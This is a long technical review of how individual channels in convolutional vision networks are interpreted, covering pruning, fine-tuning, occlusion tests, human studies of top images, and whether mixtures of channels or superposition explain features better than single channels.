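Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tried to remove as much of the network as possible while preserving one channel's responses. They removed kernels, the parts of a filter that each connect one earlier channel to one later channel. They scored every kernel in the layers leading to the chosen channel by its output times the effect of that output on the channel. Then they kept the highest-scoring kernels and set the others to zero, without retraining.

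The measure of success was the Pearson correlation between the channel's old and new responses to 2,000 random ImageNet photographs. A correlation of 1 means that the new responses are the old ones rescaled by a positive factor and shifted by a constant, so the images keep their order.

Thirteen of the 12,864 kernels leading to channel 56, in the third convolutional layer of an AlexNet, were enough to produce responses that correlated highly with the original ones. With so few kernels, Hamblin and colleagues could draw the whole path from the image to the channel. The channel appears mainly to detect a magenta dot to the right of centre, although a synthetic image generated to activate it had suggested something far more complicated.

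The most extreme pruning, which kept 0.1 per cent of the kernels, left 81 per cent of the channels with no path from the image. With half of the kernels kept, all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers had a correlation above 0.99. But Hamblin and colleagues had trained this version of AlexNet to use fewer kernels, and roughly 40 per cent of the kernels in those layers were already close to zero, so removing half of them was a much milder change than it sounds.

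A channel's top images could change even if its old and new responses have a correlation of 0.99. When the new responses are predicted linearly from the old ones, the prediction errors have a standard deviation 14 per cent as large as that of the new responses (√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14). Errors of that size could easily reorder images with similar scores. Hamblin and colleagues did not report how many of the top images stayed at the top.

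They also pruned for one kind of image at a time. Channel 9 in the last convolutional layer responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They chose one set of kernels to preserve the response to terriers and another to preserve the response to cylinders, then gradually shrank both sets. Each set still responded correctly to its own images after its response to the other kind had changed. The two sets used mostly the same kernels in the first layer but differed in later ones.

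As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and cylinder images, split the mixture into two random halves and chose a set of kernels for each half. The two sets were largely the same, and each worked about as well for the other half as for its own. The difference between the kernels chosen for terriers and those chosen for cylinders must therefore come from what the images show.

Hamblin and colleagues argue that separate sets of kernels are evidence of two distinct features, because a single hidden feature would need the same kernels for both kinds of image. Another of their experiments weakens this argument. For a channel in the fourth layer that appears to detect concentric circles, they chose one set of kernels to preserve its response to an arc at one angle and another set for an arc at a different angle. The overlap between the two sets was below 0.1, although both arcs are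 parts of a circle. A channel can evidently use separate sets of kernels either because it responds to unrelated things or because it builds one feature from several parts. The cosine threshold used by Hesse and colleagues doesn't distinguish these cases either.

### From dogs to waterfalls

Splitting and pruning either leave the remaining weights unchanged or divide them up, while fine-tuning can change all of them. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017), Zhou, Bau and Torralba tracked the last convolutional layer of AlexNets as they were fine-tuned from recognising objects to recognising kinds of place, or the reverse. They labelled the channels with Network Dissection during fine-tuning, using the same set of labelled images each time.

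In the network retrained from objects to places, a channel that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and one labelled as detecting the colour green came to detect baseball fields. In the network retrained from places to objects, channels that had detected various other things came to detect dogs' ears and heads. This makes sense because many ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

Some channels kept similar colours or textures. A waterfall is white, like the dogs, and a baseball field is mostly green. Since each label is only the best match on a list, a new label can make a channel seem to have changed more than it has. Zhou and colleagues also show only four selected channels, so we can't tell from them how common such changes are.

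Across the whole layer, a network trained on objects had detectors for 21 kinds of object, and one trained on places had them for 40. When the object network learned places, its count first fell and then rose, so some of the old detectors seem to have disappeared before new ones replaced them. When the place network learned objects, its count fell slowly.

Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, measured the change in the top images directly. They took a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it to recognise 25 styles of painting. They ranked the same set of about 70,000 paintings before and after fine-tuning, and compared each channel's top 100.

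The average overlap was high in the early layers and fell steadily with depth. One channel that detected arches kept 46 of its original top 100 paintings and now responded more strongly to larger arches. Two random sets of 100 would share only 0.14 paintings on average, which means much of the channel's old ranking had survived. Some decline with depth is to be expected, because a deep channel's inputs change, and this can alter its responses even if its own weights stay the same.

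Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned the network twice with the same settings. Only the random starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the paintings differed. After one run, a channel in the middle of the network responded to buildings. After the other, the same channel responded to both buildings and colourful flowers. With other settings, its top images were all black and white. The new task therefore doesn't determine what a given channel will detect, and one run is not enough to show that recognising styles of painting requires this channel to detect buildings.

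Nanfack and colleagues found that a channel's top images can change while the network's accuracy and much of the channel's full image ranking stay the same.

Neither of the fine-tuning studies checked whether another channel had taken over the old feature. The network fine-tuned to recognise places may have lost its detector for white dogs or kept one in a different channel.

### Removing the training images behind a concept

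In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) removed training images and retrained the network from scratch, rather than fine-tuning it on new images. They wanted to find out whether a network learns a concept from a few crucial examples or from many.

They trained 20 copies of a ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, and studied two concepts: snakes, and boundaries between finely detailed and smooth areas, such as fur against a plain background. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to detect it from the outputs of one layer. They then used TRAK to estimate how much each training photograph had influenced the classifier's answers, removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential photographs, retrained the networks and trained new classifiers.

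The new classifiers detected both concepts as accurately as the old ones, even with 10,000 photographs missing. Konz and colleagues conclude that removing the photographs did not change where in the network the concept is located, and that a network learns about a concept from a wide range of examples.

"Location" here means a layer, not a channel. Even for layers, the evidence is limited, because the tests after the removal covered only the third of the network's four groups of layers. The concepts were as easy to detect there as before, but they might have become easier or harder to detect elsewhere. The test for fine detail next to smooth areas also used only 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points, and the test would have missed a smaller effect.

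The removed photographs may not have been much more influential than the rest, either. The training set contained only about 2,200 photographs of snakes, so at least 7,800 of the 10,000 most influential photographs for that concept showed something else. Konz and colleagues note that most examples of a concept had similar influence scores, so removing some of them should make little difference.

The test closest to single channels restricted the classifiers to a small number of channels. These classifiers were less accurate than those that used the whole layer, and removing the influential photographs again made no difference. A similar number of channels therefore carried about as much information about each concept before and after the removal. They may not have been the same channels, and comparing channel indices could not have shown whether they were, because the networks had been trained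 separately.

### Why channel numbers don't carry over

Before training, the channels in a layer differ only in their random weights, so channel 12 is no more likely than channel 77 to become an ear detector. Swapping channels along with their weights doesn't change the network's output, so a layer of 256 channels has 256 × 255 × … × 1 equivalent arrangements. The random starting weights largely determine which one training produces.

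Suppose two networks learn the same 256 features, each in a random order. On average, only one feature will have the same channel number in both. Someone who compared channels with the same number would find different top images for almost every channel, and could wrongly conclude that hardly any features had survived retraining.

Fine-tuned networks are easier to compare because they start from the same weights. In the study of paintings, the average distance between a layer's weights before and after fine-tuning was 1.26. For a network trained from scratch on the same paintings, and for longer, the distance from its random starting weights was 8.13. Two fine-tuned copies with the same settings were 1.23 apart. If they had moved equally far in unrelated directions, they would have been about 1.8 apart (1.26 × √2), so part of the change was common to both. It is therefore still reasonable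 to look for a channel's old feature in the same channel after fine-tuning, especially in the early layers.

Researchers have to match channels across separately trained networks by what the channels respond to. One method looks for the one-to-one pairing that makes the paired units as similar as possible overall. Bağcı and colleagues use it to test whether repeated runs of a sparse autoencoder find the same directions, since each run lists them in an arbitrary order. Their own new units are easier to match because each comes from a particular unit of an unchanged network, and the team pairs only units that come from the same original unit.

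Sometimes there is no match to find. Suppose one network has a channel for ears, with output *e*, and a channel for snouts, with output *s*. In another network, the two corresponding channels have the outputs

*p* = (*e* + *s*)/√2 and *q* = (*e* − *s*)/√2

Neither of these is an ear channel, but a linear classifier can still recover the ears exactly, because (*p* + *q*)/√2 = *e*. Konz and colleagues argue more generally that if one layer's outputs are a rotated version of another's, rotating the classifier's weights in the same way leaves its answers unchanged. They therefore compared the classifiers' accuracy rather than which channels they used.

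An exact rotation is a simplification, because ReLU would set *q* to zero whenever the snout signal was stronger than the ear signal. But the example shows why classifiers can be equally accurate on two networks even if only one network has a channel for ears.

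## Does a top image lose its rank when the supposed feature is taken out?

Researchers can also leave the network as it is and change a photograph. If a channel detects dogs' ears, covering or repainting the ear in one of its top images should lower the channel score. The researcher runs the edited photograph through the network to get its new score. Its new rank is one plus the number of other images in the original ranking that score higher.

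In an invented example, a photograph of a dog ranks 3rd of 50,000 for some channel. Repainting the ear as plain fur drops it to 20,000th place, while repainting an equally large patch of the background drops it only to 12th. The first fall is 40 percentile points. The second is 0.02, which could easily come from images with nearly equal responses trading places. In this photograph, then, the channel's response depends on something in the area of the ear.

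The background patch is the baseline. A photograph in 3rd place can rise at most two places but can fall almost 50,000, so nearly any disturbance will lower its rank.

Percentiles can also make a large loss look small. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, as the positive activations of one curve detector roughly did, the fall to 12th place corresponds to losing 14 per cent of the score, and the fall to 20,000th to losing 91 per cent. A photograph that lost half its score would fall to about 387th place, less than one percentile point below where it started. It therefore helps to report the scores as well as the ranks.

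Using the maximum as the channel score can also hide a loss of activation. If the dog has two ears and the editor repaints one, the other may keep the maximum almost unchanged, while the mean might fall by half.

Removing the ear tests whether the channel needs it in that photograph. Another test is whether an ear in a new image is enough to produce a strong response. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran this second kind of test in *Letting the neural code speak*, using computer models that predict the responses of individual neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. A language model described what each neuron seemed to prefer, based on the 15 images that activated it most and the 15 that activated it least, out of 1.2 million. An image generator then made new pictures from the description. In area V4, these pictures drove 96.1 per cent of the 205 neurons above the 95th percentile of their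 responses to natural images, compared with about 10 per cent for random images. The descriptions clearly capture something that excites the neurons. But 60,000 of the 1.2 million images lie above the 95th percentile, so a picture can pass this test and still rank far below the top 15.

### Can people tell which part of an image matters?

If a channel's top images show what it responds to, someone who has studied them should be able to predict which edit to an image will reduce the channel's response most. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They used 18 channels of GoogLeNet, two from each of nine layers, and scored each image by the mean of the channel's activation map.

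For each channel, they took the photographs that activated it most, out of about 600,000 from ImageNet. They made two versions of each photograph, both with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16 per cent of the image, covered with the average colour of the pixels underneath. In one version, the square was where it lowered the channel's activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants saw both versions and chose the one that activated the channel more strongly, so guessing would be right half of the time.

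Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, saw different examples of what activates the channel. Two of the researchers also took the test under all five conditions:

| Examples shown | Online participants | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine top photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five top photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
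| Nine top photographs, blurred except for the most important square | 66% | 70% |

People could guess correctly 60 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the channel, and seeing examples raised this by only about 7 percentage points. The kind of example made no significant difference. Synthetic images had no advantage, although researchers had often assumed that they isolate what causes a channel's response, and blurring everything except the important part of each photograph didn't help either.

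Simple rules that ignore the channel did nearly as well. Choosing the version whose square covered the less varied area was right 63 per cent of the time. Three of the researchers also judged individually which square hid less of the main object, and choosing that version was right 63 per cent of the time too. A majority vote among the three would have been right about 70 per cent of the time, better than the average online participant did with any kind of example.

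Borowski and colleagues' earlier matching task included the same 18 channels, and people given photographs as examples chose correctly 92 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible, because someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the channel responds to the ears, the snout or the fur. Top images therefore help people recognise which photographs activate a channel much more than they help people identify the feature responsible.

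This is evidence about what people can learn from top images, but it doesn't show that the channels lack a clear feature. Accuracy varied widely between channels. People did well on one that seems to respond to a yellow-and-black pattern, and clearly worse than chance on another. They also tended to do better when the two versions' activations differed more. A fixed-size square can't neatly cover a thin or scattered feature, and if the channel's activation is about the same with the square in either position, people have little to predict.

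### The patch has edges of its own

Covering part of a photograph also adds a new pattern to it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Across the dataset, its predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original object. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first, so the pattern of black squares probably affected them more than the loss of what was underneath.

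Zimmermann and colleagues had checked their own squares for this problem and found little sign of it. For 97.8 per cent of the images they tested, the network's five most likely answers overlapped with those for the uncovered photograph, though this is a lenient test if one shared answer was enough. A single 90-pixel square also has only 360 pixels of border, while the same area in scattered 16-pixel patches can have about 2,000. But both checks concern the network's final answer, and a channel in an early layer might respond strongly to the border of a square even if that answer stays the same.

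The new edges created by the patch can distort the test in either direction. An image may keep its rank because the patch adds four straight lines and the channel responds to them. It may also lose its rank while the channel's own feature is still visible, if straight lines inhibit the channel.

Jain and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the ResNet on photographs with half of the patches missing. This doesn't help someone who wants to test a particular channel, because the same channel in the retrained network may respond to something else. Leaving patches out of a vision transformer's input largely removed the bias in their experiments, but a researcher can't do this with a convolutional network, because its filters need a complete grid of values.

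*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proposes layer masking as an alternative to filling the covered area with grey or black. Layer masking applies the mask to the activation maps inside the network as well as to the image, with the aim of making the network ignore the covered area completely. The study compares these methods, mainly on a ResNet-50. It also finds that the shape of the mask can bias the result. For example, a grey patch cut exactly to the outline of an ear still has the shape of an ear, so a square or an irregular blob is safer.

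The simplest remedy is to move the same patch to other places in the photograph and repeat the test with several fill colours, because the choice of colour can affect the result. Jain and colleagues used eight colours with LIME, a method that ranks the regions of an image by covering them and measuring how the network's output changes. For the ResNet, the rankings from different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings did.

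A researcher can also check whether the patch itself activates the channel. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) calculates

activation in the covered area = active pixels inside the patch / all active pixels

The paper applies this calculation to heatmaps of the regions that support the network's answer, but it also works for a channel's activation map. If a patch covers 16 per cent of the image but contains half of the active pixels, the channel is probably responding to the patch or its border. This is only a rough guide in deep layers, because each position in the map receives input from a large part of the image.

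### Repainting changes more than the ear

Repainting the ear as fur avoids hard edges, but the fur itself may excite or inhibit the channel. A response to other parts of the head may also depend on having an ear nearby. Repeating the edit with different replacements, such as fur, grass and a woollen hat, helps to separate the effect of losing the ear from the effect of the replacement.

Generative models make such edits easy, but a network may respond differently to their output than to a photograph. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) tested this in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* with an InceptionV3 trained to recognise scenes. They studied 64 neurons in its last hidden layer rather than channels. For each photograph, they generated one image from a list of its objects and another from both the list and the photograph.

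When a neuron's label matched an object in the photograph, the real photograph activated the neuron more strongly in 66 per cent of comparisons with images generated from the list alone, and in 74 per cent with images generated from the photograph. Blurring and compression did not fully explain the difference. So an edited photograph may lose rank partly because a generative model has processed it.

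The difference looked far larger, at 92 to 96 per cent, for neurons the researchers selected because the real photograph activated them strongly. Much of that increase probably comes from the selection. If a neuron is close to its maximum for one image, almost any other image will activate it less, just as almost any edit will lower the rank of a photograph in 3rd place.

A good control is to have the generative model repaint the ear twice, once as fur and once as a different ear. Both versions then carry traces of the model, so the difference between their scores comes mostly from the presence of an ear. Repainting a patch of background with the same model would show how much the traces alone affect the score.

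### Features that disappear together

Repainting a dog's ear removes the ear, but also a triangle, a patch of brown, a fold of fur and part of the outline of the head, so a drop in rank does not show which of these the channel responds to. Dreyer and colleagues described a ResNet-50 channel whose top images include dogs' ears and toy windmills, apparently because it responds to triangular shapes. If someone repainted the ears in the dog photographs, those images would probably lose their rank, which would seem to confirm that the channel detects ears.

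The remedy is to change one property at a time. In the invented photograph, the editor could replace the ear with a plain grey triangle. If the photograph returns to 9th place, the channel responds to the shape even without an ear. If it stays near 20,000th, the editor could restore the ear but paint it blue to test for colour, or keep its fur and flatten its outline. Photographs in which the properties occur separately, such as those of the windmills, allow the same comparison without editing.

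Researchers can't easily be sure that the list of properties is complete, because each edit can only rule out an explanation they have thought of. So recent work has tried to automate both proposing explanations and testing them.

### Do interventions explain more than top images?

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 compare explanations based on top images with explanations that also use interventions. None tested hidden channels in a convolutional network, so their results are only indirect evidence about channels.

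Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tools to find top images, generate new images and edit existing ones. This agent generates a hypothesis about what a vision model relies on and tests it with new images. It then generates ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the two sets' scores don't differ clearly enough, it starts another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

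The researchers tested the agent on 130 models they had built to rely on a known attribute, such as a bird detector that scores birds lower when there is no beach. The tests used the models' scores for whole objects, not single units inside the models. The agent's descriptions predicted these scores better than descriptions based only on top images. For models that relied strongly on their attribute, a language model given the right answer chose the agent's description over those of three rival methods about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference between the methods. The agent also beat the one rival that edited images but did not check its conclusions, so part of the improvement came from the repeated checking. The study doesn't isolate how much came from the edits.

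The agent found both attributes for four of the five models that required them together, but for only one of the five that responded to either attribute alone. For example, it described a detector for benches that were wooden or on a beach as preferring traditional park benches in natural settings. Polysemantic channels, which respond to several unrelated features, pose the same problem.

Li and colleagues also applied the agent to CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer, and to YOLOv8, a convolutional network that locates objects. The agent concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers then checked these conclusions on real photographs. All the differences went in the expected direction, but the gap between pictures with and without a classroom shrank from 0.05 on generated images to 0.02 on photographs,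 while the gap for crosswalks doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. Generated images can therefore be a poor guide to the size of an effect in photographs.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, changed activations instead of images. They studied features that sparse autoencoders found in the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, both vision transformers. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one feature's direction to its activations at every position, and prompted the attached language model to describe the image. Using a blank image avoids misleading background objects.

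They judged each explanation by generating images from it and measuring how often these activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, the result was 68 per cent with steering alone, 79 per cent with the top five images, and 84 per cent when they steered the encoder while it processed the top images. For InternVL3, the figures were 66, 78 and 83 per cent. Steering thus improved the explanations when added to top images, but worked less well than top images when used alone. Adding random directions of the same size gave much worse explanations, so the benefit came from the particular feature.

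Steering helped most clearly with features that occur together. From one feature's top images, the language model wrote the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' explanations differed most in how well they matched the active regions. In InternVL3, top images led to an explanation about an animal for 125 features that steering had linked to the background. When the researchers covered everything in the top images that did not activate the feature, the number was 19. This suggests that covering the irrelevant parts of top images prevents many of these mistakes. The counts don't show how common the mistakes are, because they treat the steering explanation as correct and come from the most extreme cases.

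Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turned the altered activations back into pictures. They used features that sparse autoencoders had found in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, again vision transformers. For each image patch where the feature was most active, they calculated

new activations = old activations + (γ − 1) × strength of the feature × its direction

A γ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. A decoder reconstructs the image from the new activations. The top images of one feature showed birds with pale tails, which left it unclear whether the feature represented the tail's colour, its position or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter.

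To test whether these reconstructions help, they showed the language model GPT-5.6-Terra various kinds of evidence about a feature, followed by two similar photographs. It had to choose the one that activated the feature more strongly. They used 5,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. These are the results for DINOv3, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
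|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding reconstructions to the top images improved results on three of the four datasets, by 1 to 2 points, and worsened them on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, reconstructions helped on all four, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. But ordinary photographs that barely activated the feature helped more in every case, by up to 6.9 points, and they require no intervention. Someone who wants a better label for a channel should probably start with similar photographs that do not activate it.

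The edited reconstructions were not always reliable. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the encoder, the feature's activation had changed as intended only 64.4 per cent of the time, rising in pictures meant to show more of the feature and falling in those meant to show less. The figure was 87.0 per cent for features of the token that summarises the whole image.

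## Do mixtures of channels carry cleaner features than single channels?

A researcher can rank images by a weighted mixture of channels as easily as by one channel. If the weights are random, the mixture is a random direction, and there is no obvious reason for its top images to have anything in common.

Mixtures of channels often do carry cleaner features than single channels. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the top images for single units with those for random directions in the same layer, using AlexNet and a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. In the digit network, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet's random directions also produced sets of photographs that seemed to belong together. Szegedy and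 colleagues concluded that a layer's information lies in its whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

They judged the images by eye and showed only a few rows. Digits are also an easy case, since any ten examples of the digit 2 will share a stroke or a loop. But Bolukbasi and colleagues later had people judge the sentences that ranked highest for single neurons in a language model and for random mixtures of neurons, and the mixtures did as well as the single neurons.

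A simple property of layers can explain these results. If a layer responds to two photographs in nearly the same way, their scores will be close in every direction. (For weights whose squares add up to 1, the two scores can't differ by more than the distance between the photographs' sets of channel scores.) So if a photograph of a monarch butterfly comes first for a random direction, other photographs that produce similar responses in the layer will be near the top too. Coherent top images are therefore evidence that the layer groups similar images together, but they are only weak evidence that any particular direction is special.

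### Rotating the axes

Zhou and colleagues used Network Dissection to test the claim that random directions are as meaningful as channels. The method compares the image regions where a channel responds to labelled regions across a whole dataset. If the claim is true, replacing every channel with a random direction should leave about as many matches with labelled concepts.

They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that recognises places. At each position in the activation maps, they multiplied the 256 values by a random rotation matrix. This gave 256 new values, each a random mixture of all the channels, with the new directions at right angles to one another. A rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it and give the same answers as before.

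The number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 per cent. With partial rotations, the count fell further as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the count dropped in both.

They also checked whether a network could learn from the rotated layer. They kept the convolutional layers fixed, then reset and retrained the layers after them. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. The rotated layer was therefore about as useful as the original for recognising places, although far fewer of its directions matched anything on the list.

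This is strong evidence that channels differ from random directions. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the measure counts distinct concepts. If 50 of the rotated directions all matched "sky", they would add only one to the count.

One example helps reconcile the two studies. After the rotation, the best mixture for detecting heads had top images that looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset it overlapped with heads less than the best channel did. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, where mixtures and channels can look equally good.

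How special the channels are depends on training. An AlexNet with batch normalisation had far fewer matches than one without, though their accuracy was about the same. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

### Better than random, but still mixed

Training may favour aligning features with single channels because ReLU acts on each channel separately. If a feature raises some channels and lowers others, ReLU may remove the decreases by setting negative values to zero, but it preserves a feature that only raises a single channel.

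But a channel can respond to two features and still be much closer to each of them than a random direction typically is. In a layer with 256 channels, the similarity between a random direction and any given feature is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. If the directions for clocks and cauliflowers are at right angles, a channel exactly halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, more than 11 times the typical value for a random direction. Network Dissection could easily label this channel a clock detector, and a random rotation would destroy the match, even though the channel is polysemantic and responds equally to clocks and cauliflowers.

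The rotation test therefore compares channels with a weak alternative, so it doesn't show whether a well-chosen mixture would match clocks better than the channel does.

The answer may also vary within a layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network's most important or frequent features may each have a dedicated neuron, while less important features share the remaining neurons.

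### Three features in two channels

The superposition hypothesis explains why some features would have to share. A worked case needs only two channels, *a* and *b*, and three features. Suppose the channels can be negative, as they can in a layer without a final ReLU, and that each feature changes them as follows:

- An ear adds 0.87 to *a* and 0.5 to *b*.
- A car front subtracts 0.87 from *a* and adds 0.5 to *b*.
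- A wheel leaves *a* unchanged and subtracts 1 from *b*.

These three directions are 120 degrees apart, as far from one another as three directions in a plane can be. The next layer reads each feature by taking a weighted sum along its direction and applying ReLU:

ear = ReLU(0.87*a* + 0.5*b*)

car front = ReLU(−0.87*a* + 0.5*b*)

wheel = ReLU(−*b*)

| In the image | *a* | *b* | Ear reading | Car-front reading | Wheel reading |
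|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ear and car front | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel *b* is polysemantic, because its top images show both ears and car fronts. No channel has wheels among its top images, so someone examining the channels one at a time would conclude that the layer doesn't represent wheels. Yet the next layer detects a wheel perfectly when the wheel appears alone.

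An ear produces false signals of −0.5 for the other two features, and ReLU removes them. This method fails when features appear together. If an image contains an ear and a car front, both readings are half as strong as they should be, and an image with all three features gives the same readings as an image with none.

If three features each appear independently in 5 per cent of images, about 14 per cent of images contain at least one, but only 0.7 per cent contain two or more. Rare features can therefore share channels with little interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement, which Elhage and colleagues had seen small networks learn.

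Polysemantic channels don't prove superposition, however. Rotating a layer's axes can produce them without any overlap between the features' directions, and they can also arise in networks with spare capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemantic units of a trained network. Superposition therefore remains a plausible but unproven explanation for any particular channel.

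Superposition also means that a poor score from a linear classifier doesn't prove that a feature is missing from a layer. When features are rare, the two channels in the table together contain almost all the information about each feature, but a weighted sum of them without ReLU can account for only two-thirds of a feature's variance. Shi and colleagues work out a more extreme case, with two features in one dimension, where a linear classifier can account for at most half.

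### Searching for better directions

In a real layer, nobody knows the directions in advance. Fong and Vedaldi fitted mixtures to labelled concepts, but several methods look for directions without labels:

- K-means clustering sorts images into a chosen number of groups by their channel scores. It assigns each image to the most similar group average, recalculates the averages and repeats. Each average then serves as a direction.
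- Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the channel scores of all images as sums of a few patterns. Each pattern is a set of weights over the channels, and no pattern or amount can be negative, so patterns can add up but never cancel.
- A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of units, usually more than there are channels, and tries to reconstruct the channels' values from as few active units as possible.

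In a standard sparse autoencoder, the activity of the new units is *z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of channel values at one position. A second set of weights turns *z* back into an estimate of *x*. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × average activity of the new units

A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction worse. In the case above, a sparse autoencoder could learn one unit for each of the three features, but principal component analysis could not, because it finds at most as many directions as there are channels.

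In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared several of these methods on a ResNet-50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They scored each direction by the similarity of its top five images, measured with a program that approximates human judgements. The program's scores matched people's choices reasonably well only for channels in early layers, so the comparison covers only the first of the network's four groups of layers.

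The top images for directions from K-means resembled one another more than those for single channels did. They also resembled one another more than those for directions from principal component analysis, matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference. The advantage over channels also held in a matching task with less extreme images, and was largest when the program compared images only by colour.

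However, Klindt and colleagues found a similar gap in untrained networks. These have random weights and have learned no features, so the gap must come from the images and the structure of the network. K-means also groups images with similar activations, which gives it an advantage on a score based on how similar images look. The result is good evidence that some mixtures have more coherent top images than single channels, but weak evidence that training stored features in those mixtures.

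The same study summed the activity of every pair of channels in the layer. Most sums had less coherent top images than the better of the two channels alone, but a substantial minority had more coherent ones. Pairing helped least for the channels that were already most coherent, as one would expect if some channels each carry a single feature and others share several features.

### Do people find mixtures clearer?

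*Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these comparisons with human participants. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 138, 133 and 122 who passed the practice and attention checks. They used 80 channels from 43 layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

Participants did almost the same matching task as in the study by Borowski and colleagues, with strongly and weakly activating images as examples. Each person worked only with channels or only with mixtures.

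To find a mixture for each channel, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated the channel most. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's activity on those images, which gave ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. They then took the 2,500 images that activated the original channel most and the 400 that activated it least, and ranked all 2,900 by that direction.

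| Experiment | Mixtures | Single channels |
|---|---|---|
| I: basic task | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II: with semantic controls | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III: photographs combined with synthetic images | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The second experiment controlled for a shortcut. If a channel's top images show fish and its bottom images show monkeys, a participant can answer correctly by spotting the monkey, without knowing what the channel responds to. Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating images from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from broader categories if there weren't enough. The gap between mixtures and channels grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers think the controls only partly removed the shortcut.

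All three differences between mixtures and channels were significant, though the first only narrowly (*p* = 0.04). Mixtures reduced errors by about 22 per cent in the first experiment and 37 per cent in the second. The advantage also grew with depth, so mixtures helped most in the layers where researchers usually look for object detectors. But the advantage isn't enormous, since Zimmermann and colleagues had reported a score of about 83 per cent for single channels of a ResNet-50 in nearly the same task, as high as the mixtures scored in the first experiment.

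The main limitation is that each mixture was the most common pattern among one channel's own top 300 images. If those images showed 200 clocks and 100 cauliflowers, the method would probably keep a clock direction and drop the cauliflowers. The clock direction's top images would be easier to recognise, but they wouldn't show everything the channel responds to. The experiment therefore shows that a researcher can extract a clearer pattern from a channel's top images, but not that a complete set of mixtures would describe the layer better than its channels do.

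Colin and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the mixtures. They set each channel or mixture to zero on the 300 images that activated it most and measured the drop in the logit, the network's score for a class before it converts scores to probabilities. Zeroing mixtures lowered the logit significantly more than zeroing channels in every group of layers except the first, and the difference was greatest in the deepest group.

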